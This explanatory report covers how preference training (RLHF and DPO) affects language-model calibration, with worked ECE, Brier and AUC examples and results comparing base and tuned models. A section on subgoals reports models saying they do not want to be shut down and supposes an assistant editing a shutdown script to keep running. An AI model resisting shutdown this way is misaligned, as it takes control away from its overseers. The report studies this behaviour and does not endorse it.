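# How reinforcement learning from human feedback affects calibration, overconfidence and stated subgoals

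## How preference training works and how a model's confidence is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and developers have used some version of it on many of the leading assistants since then.

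Over the same years, researchers reported side effects. Assistants are often less well calibrated than the models they were trained from, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely. Their wrong answers may also sound more confident or persuade more people, and they may more often state goals that nobody gave them, such as avoiding shutdown. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from RLHF, because developers use several kinds of training to turn a raw text predictor into a finished assistant.

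### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The resulting base model takes any text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

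A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave his name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

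Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), does the first part of that conversion. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, which the model learns to imitate. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this stage and the ones after it, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose example answers went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

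The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The judgements were noisy, with two contractors agreeing 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. Each comparison records which answer a contractor preferred, but not how likely either answer is to be correct.

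The reward model turns these comparisons into a number. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r, and developers usually build it from the instruction-tuned model by swapping the output layer for one that produces a single value. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B equals sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, over all pairs,

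loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes its score up relative to the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. An answer's accuracy affects the loss only to the extent that labellers noticed it and preferred it. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others'. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had been trained on.

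In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization or PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human judges these answers. The score arrives once, for the answer as a whole, so a fact, the caveat beside it and the tone of both share a single number. Developers also charge the model for drifting from where it started. The full objective is to maximise

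E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the current model π writes, and π_start the model at the beginning of this stage, normally the instruction-tuned one. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π writes, of log(π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts probability on answers that π_start found unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log ratio of 1.39, so at β = 0.1 it pays a penalty of 0.14 points of reward.

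According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The model that exactly maximises the objective is π_start with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This matters for calibration because that factor need not track how likely the answer is to be right.

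Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. It keeps the pairwise loss and replaces the reward with β · log(π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)). Training on a fixed set of pairs then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and the starting model remains the reference point.

In this report, "preference training" means both RLHF and DPO. It is now one of several training stages. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes the Tülu 3 recipe as instruction tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million preference pairs, then a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek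 trained its reasoning model, R1, in a different order, with a long RLVR stage early on and preference reward models only in a final mixed stage.

Humans also play a smaller part in "human feedback" than they once did. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that most of the DPO data for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 comes from two sets of 125,000 pairs, one built with a heuristic and the other judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), bases the heuristic on the idea that a model learns more from the gap in quality between a pair's two answers than from the quality of either one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, includes a stage called RLHF that takes all its rewards from an existing public reward model and collects no new human labels.

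A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant measures the combined effect of every training stage. A researcher needs the checkpoint from just before preference training to isolate its effect. Results from a training pipeline that uses an AI judge do not directly show what human raters prefer.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Researchers have three common ways of saying how confident it was.

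Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token that stands for its answer. If "Canberra" is option B in a multiple-choice question and the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to the token "B", its token confidence is 0.82. For answers with several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that longer answers don't get lower confidence just because they have more tokens.

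Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model gives when asked how sure it is. If it writes "Canberra, 90% sure", its stated confidence is 0.9. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompt models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer.

Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree. If the model answers the question 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and 14 of the answers are Canberra, its sampled confidence is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that confident models "should yield stable answers across repeated generations". However, a model can also give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

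These figures can disagree for the same model and question because they are produced in different ways. The model generates a stated "90%" token by token, like the rest of its answer, so the number need not match the probability it assigns to "Canberra". Raters and reward models can favour a stated confidence because it appears in the text, whereas raters never see token probabilities. Sampled confidence can differ from token confidence because a model may split its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Each wording may then have a low probability, but grouping sampled answers by meaning counts them together.

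For the five models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token confidence on the same questions.

Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets, measuring the probability of the same answers after different prompts. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether token or stated confidence appeared better calibrated. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the five models, so a prompt that looks neutral may distort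 comparisons between base models and assistants by shifting one set of scores more than the other.

Some methods combine these categories. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one that reads the probabilities of all ten possible first digits when the model is about to write its confidence as a decimal, then uses them to compute an average confidence. A model that puts 0.6 on the digit 9 and 0.4 on the digit 5 will most often state a confidence above 90%, but its average under this method is 0.79.

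The best measure of confidence depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people who chat with an assistant see only its text. The same is true of most programs that act on its output. The paper adds that readers also infer confidence from hedges, refusals and expressions of doubt, even where no number appears. Token confidence is still better for studying how training changed the model's probabilities.

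### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration in which average confidence exceeds accuracy.

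The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin take the absolute difference between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, then average these differences with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

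If a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.65, the answers fall into two bins. In the first, it gets 48 of 60 right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. In the second, it gets 26 of 40 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by each bin's share of the questions, or 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

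Mean confidence over all 100 answers is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.74, so the model is overconfident by 0.09 overall. This equals the ECE only because the model is not underconfident in either bin. ECE ignores whether a bin's gap comes from overconfidence or underconfidence, but opposite errors within a bin cancel out, which is one reason ECE depends on how a researcher draws the bins.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p = q, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because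 a model that reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The worked example has 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, which make 1,924 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 672 pairs and the two tie in 940, so the AUC is (672 + 470)/1,924, or 0.59.

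The table compares that model with three other invented ones.

| Answers and confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at 0.95 (48 right), 40 at 0.65 (26 right) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| The same answers, with 0.95 changed to 0.80 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 at 0.74 (74 right) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50 at 0.99 (all right), 50 at 0.85 (all wrong) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The model in the bottom row is badly calibrated but ranks its answers perfectly. It gives 85% confidence to answers that are never right, yet a user who knew this could discard every answer below 0.9 and never act on a mistake. Replacing each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level would fix its calibration. No such relabelling would help the model that gives 0.74 to every answer, because its confidence carries no information about individual answers. Raising all of a model's confidences by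 an equal amount preserves their ranking, so the AUC stays the same, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. If training worsens ECE but leaves AUC unchanged, the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but the values match its accuracy less closely.

In real measurements, too, AUC can change while ECE barely does. In the experiment by Kim and Kang, mean ECE for token confidence was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the confidence prompt, but AUC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The direction of the error also changed. Confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the confidence prompt. A study that reports only ECE could miss both changes.

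Developers of the newest commercial models often don't publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, but it helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from open models and older systems.

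### Goals a model states and goals it acts on

The remaining side effect concerns subgoals, which are intermediate goals useful for many different ends. Staying in operation and gaining resources such as money or computing power are two examples, because they help with almost any long task. The worry is that a system might adopt these subgoals without being asked to.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists "not wanting to be shut down" among the undesirable preferences that models with RLHF training have expressed, citing a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. Stating a goal is different from acting on it. A model states a goal through its answers, for example by choosing "no" when asked whether it would consent to being switched off. It acts on a goal when it takes steps that serve it, for example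 when an assistant with access to a computer edits the script that would have stopped it, without being told to.

What a model says about wanting to survive may not match what it does. A base model can plead for survival because its prompt resembles science fiction and its training text includes many stories in which robots plead. An assistant trained to give modest answers about itself could deny any interest in continuing to run and still disable a shutdown script while pursuing its task. Questionnaire answers are therefore evidence of what training has made a model likely to write, and claims about its behaviour need to be tested in a setting where it can act.

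The case against preference training comes down to three claims:

- After preference training, a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well than before. Token, stated and sampled confidence each need their own test, and the comparison has to include the instruction-tuned model as well as the base model.
- Its wrong answers come with more confidence or convince more people. The first half needs confidence scores for the wrong answers, and the second needs human readers and a count of how often they accept an answer that is false.
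- It more often states subgoals that nobody gave it. The test is the same set of questions put to the model before and after preference training, and a higher count does not by itself establish that the model would act on them.

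## How much calibration is lost between base model and assistant

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts GPT-4's calibration straight after pretraining and again after RLHF, using a subset of MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI sorted the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D on each question into bins, then plotted how often the options in each bin were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after RLHF, about ten times as high.

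GPT-4 lost calibration without becoming less capable. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used to test it, such as the bar exam, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. The RLHF model did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from tempting false ones.

GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 covers all four answer options, which makes it smaller than it would be for the top option alone. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on its top option and 0.01 on each of the others, and its top option is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.27 if only the top option counts. If all four options count, a quarter of the probabilities are too high by 0.27 and three quarters are too low by 0.09, so the ECE is 0.135, half as large. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 0.074 could mean that it was overconfident in its top option by about 15 percentage points.

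### Six open models on MMLU

The GPT-4 chart covers one model, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI has not released the base version. Open models allow a wider comparison. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured token confidence on MMLU for a smaller and a larger model from each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families.

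They also wanted to know whether the training or the chat format was to blame. Developers train assistants on conversations in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply, and earlier studies had tested assistants only in that format. Assistants also tend to open with words such as "Sure" or "Certainly", which could distort the probability of the first token. The paper therefore tests each model in three versions:

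- the base model, with a plain prompt that gives the question and options and ends in "Answer:";
- the tuned model, meaning the released assistant, with the same plain prompt;
- the tuned model in its chat format, with the question in the user's message and the reply already begun with "Answer:", so that the next token is still the letter.

The table gives the ECE for each version. The last column is the share of questions that the tuned model got wrong in the chat format.

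| Model | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Error rate, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

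Calibration got worse in all six models. On average, ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points, 13.1 from tuning and 2.7 from the chat format. Accuracy improved by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format. The average Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and calibration, still worsened from 0.153 for the base models to 0.232 for the assistants in chat format, because the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

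A model that put 100% on every answer it chose would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so the error rate helps show how bad the tuned models' ECEs are. Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.421. The ECEs of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B are 96% and 89% of their error rates, and those of the two Llama models are a little over half. In each family, the larger model lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one, partly because it made fewer mistakes and so had less room to be overconfident.

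This reading assumes that the scores cover only the option each model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe using the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did, but their numbers don't fit that description. With 58% accuracy, Gemma 3 4B could not have a Brier score above about 0.35 if the score were averaged over all four options, yet its published score is 0.416. The published scores therefore probably cover only the chosen answers, and so would not be directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.

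The sample also seems small. Of the 18 accuracies in the paper's results, 15 are multiples of 1/285, which suggests most of the runs used 285 questions, or five for each MMLU subject. With so few answers spread over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than their figures suggest. Chance cannot explain the rise from 0.043 to 0.242 in Qwen3 4B or from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B, but small differences between neighbouring columns are weak evidence of a change in calibration.

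Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the lost calibration and the chat format a lesser one. This holds on average, largely because of the Qwen and Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B the two contributed about equally, at 5 points each, and in Llama 3.1 70B the chat format contributed slightly more than tuning (2.9 points against 2.2). The paper also found that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models when asked directly for their confidence, a test discussed in a later section.

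### Short answers instead of multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are an easy case for calibration because the right answer is always among the options and the model only has to divide its probability among four letters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, instead had models write short answers to 22,267 factual questions from the public datasets PopQA and TriviaQA. They tested five pairs of base model and assistant from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

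Average ECE rose from 0.048 in the base models to 0.335 in the assistants, a wider gap than on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is also in the MMLU comparison, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262.

Accuracy fell this time, by 8 to 11 points across the models. If the assistants had kept the base models' confidence and only made more mistakes, ECE would have risen by about 9 points on average, so the fall in accuracy can account for roughly a third of the increase. The rest must come from higher confidence. Some of that higher confidence may result from how it was measured. The geometric mean covers every token in an answer, so an assistant that puts a name inside a predictable phrase gets a higher score even if it gives the name itself no higher probability.

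Huang and colleagues emphasize confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these errors and the assistants made between 560 and 2,061, with each assistant making 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. Those multiples overstate the change in reliability, because the assistants also gave many more correct answers at that level of confidence. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 1,406 confident correct answers to 4,996. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a better measure, and it should be no more than 5% in a calibrated model. It was 3% to 4% for the base models, about 11% for the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B assistants, and about 25% for the other three assistants.

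The same paper also removed the chat format, in three of the model families, and counted confident errors again:

| Model | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's parameters account for most of the increase. Their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, where just over half of the additional errors (801 of 1,567) remained with the plain prompt. About a third remained for Qwen3-8B and about 15% for Llama 3 8B. The chat format therefore seems to matter more for confident errors on short answers than for ECE on MMLU. But all of these counts are rough. Qwen3-8B's assistant has 924 confident errors here but 1,768 in the paper's main comparison, which uses the same number of questions.

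In both papers, every model tested was less well calibrated as an assistant than as a base model, across two kinds of question. The loss ranges from 5 points of ECE in Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU to 36 points in Gemma 3 4B on MMLU and in Qwen3-8B on short answers.

### What developers publish about current models

These open models are all much smaller than the leading commercial assistants, and the trend within each family doesn't show how much calibration the largest systems lose. The developers of those systems could measure the loss, since they have both the base model and the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent releases, and they describe the GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow. The nine did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

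Developers do report how often a model gets facts wrong. For the hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra made any error in its reply and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. Neither measure uses the model's confidence, so a model could halve its errors and still be just as sure of the ones that remain.

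Anthropic's figures on how often a model declines to answer are slightly more relevant to calibration loss. On factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. Abstaining is a crude expression of low confidence, so this result shows that Mythos 5.1 had a lower threshold for answering than Mythos 5, but both are finished assistants. It doesn't show how well either model's confidence matched its accuracy, or how either compared with its base model.

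No one appears to have published calibration figures for a current flagship commercial model before and after post-training. The GPT-4 chart, now more than three years old, is still the main evidence of this kind from a commercial developer.

### Why the whole gap can't be charged to human feedback

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. OpenAI labelled its second GPT-4 chart "ppo", after the reinforcement learning algorithm, but compared that model with the pretrained one rather than with a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. The rise of 0.067 therefore reflects everything OpenAI did to the model between those two points, and OpenAI does not give details of the training method. The reinforcement learning itself did not rely only on human judgements, because OpenAI says it also used rewards from classifiers built on GPT-4, which checked whether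 the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the assistants they tested "instruction-tuned", but these are finished releases, which have usually also been through preference training and sometimes RLVR. The 13.1 points that the paper attributes to instruction tuning therefore include the effects of those later stages.

The combined figure isn't an upper limit on the effect of preference training either. If supervised training had improved a model's calibration by 4 points and preference training had then worsened it by 20, the comparison would show a loss of 16. It is just as possible that supervised training caused all the loss and preference training reversed some of it. The differences between model families suggest that the details of training matter. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5 points on MMLU and Gemma 3 27B lost 14, although both are large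 open models with finished assistant training.

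## The view that the training objective stops rewarding accurate probabilities

Pretraining penalises a model whenever its probabilities don't match its data, but preference training does not. On this view, that difference is enough to explain why assistants lose calibration, even if nobody taught them to sound sure. Without that penalty, training can shift the probabilities in whatever direction raises the reward.

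### Why prediction training produces calibration

The loss in pretraining, and in instruction tuning, is cross-entropy. For each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives an answer probability p, and that answer turns out to be right a share q of the time. The expected loss is

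−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time has an expected loss of 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, even if the model learned nothing new about the questions. At a confidence of 95% the loss would be 1.229.

This argument covers multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. It is less clear why it should cover free-text answers, since the loss is computed on tokens without regard to meaning. A model could predict each token well and still be badly calibrated about whether it will answer "Canberra" or "Sydney". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why base models should also be calibrated about meanings, and why this calibration may not survive later training.

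They first group answers by meaning, so that "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" fall into one class. The model's confidence is the total probability of its largest class, so this is a form of sampled confidence.

A simple rule would lower the loss of the model that is 70% confident and right 60% of the time. Whenever the largest class has 70%, the rule multiplies the probability of every string in that class by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, which leaves the class with 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues consider all rules of this kind, in which the factor depends only on the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule would lower its loss, a condition they call local loss optimality. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such rules could lower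 its loss only slightly.

The theorem holds for any model, however it was produced. To explain why a pretrained model would meet its condition, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the model has already learned any easily learned change that would lower its loss. They find this plausible but do not prove it. The closest result they cite, by Błasiok and colleagues in 2024, is that if small networks can represent a set of changes, none of those changes would improve the best-fitting network of a somewhat larger size. Training may not find that best-fitting network.

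The remaining step is to show that the rules are easy for a language model to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a Canberra answer less likely, it has to start by adjusting the probabilities of first tokens such as "Canberra", "It's" and "The". To do that, it needs an estimate, before writing anything, of how likely it is to end up at Canberra. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such an estimate at every point in the answer, a small extra circuit is enough to make the adjustment. Their proof shows that a network could represent the change, but it is a conjecture that training would find it.

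Together these steps predict that a base model will be calibrated about meanings if it can tell, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. The prediction also assumes that the questions resemble the training text, so poor calibration on a test of common misconceptions such as TruthfulQA would not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' account.

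### A test on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five examples with answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and, where the wording could vary, used another language model to group them by meaning.

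Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Answering in a word or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts. Size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Base models were also miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

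A further experiment tested the condition about self-prediction. The researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's final answer from the question alone. They did this on GSM8K for all three styles, which gave 15 cases. The models were well calibrated in the cases where the add-on predicted their answers well. The add-on predicted badly mostly when it had to skip the reasoning, and the models were poorly calibrated in those cases. This supports the theory more directly than the contrast between base and tuned models does, because all five models had the same kind of training and only how well they could predict their own answers varied. It is still a correlation across 15 points from one model family and one dataset.

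The most useful comparison for preference training is among three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Including the SFT version separates the effect of DPO from that of the earlier stages. The result is what we would expect if the objective view is right, since SFT uses cross-entropy and DPO doesn't. However, the comparison covers only one model line, and other SFT recipes may harm calibration more.

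### What the preference objective rewards instead

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF maximises reward minus the KL penalty. If p_ref(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after this stage, the objective for a single prompt is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p_ref(y)),

with the probabilities p(y) summing to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

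r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With only two answers, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward advantage/β).

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B 0.30, and A's reward is 1 point higher. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds on A by e², or 7.39, raising them from 2.33 to 17.2, a probability of about 0.95. If the starting model was calibrated, A is right on 70% of such questions both before and after training, so the trained model is overconfident by about 25 percentage points. Training on cross-entropy would have discouraged this change, because it raises the expected loss from 0.61 to 0.91. The preference objective depends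 on how often A is right only through the reward.

The size and direction of the shift depend on the reward and on β:

| β | Odds change by a factor of | Confidence in A if A scores 1 point higher | Confidence in A if B scores 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

The corrective rules in Nakkiran's theorem perform this same operation, multiplying the probability of some answers by a factor and rescaling the rest. In pretraining, the factor that lowers the loss is the one that matches confidence to accuracy, whereas the reward determines the factor in preference training.

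Training with a perfect judge would still make the model overconfident. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and its likelier answer is right on 70% of them and its other answer on 30%. If the judge gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the likelier answer averages 0.7 points and the other averages 0.3. At β = 0.1, this difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by e⁴, or about 55, and raises the model's confidence in it from 0.70 to 0.99.

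If the model gave each answer as often as that answer was right, it would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per question, whereas always giving the likelier answer would score 0.70. A reward for correct answers therefore favours making the best guess every time, and a model that does so has a sampled confidence of 100%. This is the strongest form of the view, because it predicts overconfidence even if neither the raters nor the reward model is biased towards confident answers.

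### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had used the same formula to study whether a trained model reproduces the split of preferences among the people who judged its answers. A model trained without a penalty cannot, because it only maximises reward. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first has a slightly higher reward, so the model will always give it.

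With the penalty, the outcome depends on β and the starting model. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 1, a model that starts out indifferent ends up choosing A with probability 0.70, which matches the raters. A model that starts at 0.70 ends at 0.84, because training multiplies its original odds by the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, even the indifferent model ends above 0.999. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically vanish, preference collapse, and stress that it can happen even when the reward model describes human preferences perfectly.

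They also propose fixing this by replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability across answers. The optimal model's probabilities then match the preferences in the reward model. This would prevent the collapse, but it would not guarantee calibration. If 90% of raters preferred a false answer, a model that matched their preferences perfectly would give that answer 90% of the time.

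A year later, an overlapping group applied the idea to confidence. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that training on preference pairs makes a model favour the chosen answer more strongly than people do, and that this effect extends to questions outside the preference data. On a multiple-choice question, the model then puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is right. They tested four open models, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO, on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other datasets. The ECE for the top option ranged from 0.142 to 0.201.

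The researchers then trained each model on 3,000 more questions from the same datasets, using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter. ECE fell to between 0.024 and 0.065, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the training. GPT-4 showed no consistent preference between the models' written answers from before and after this training, so the models seem to have kept most of what they gained from preference training.

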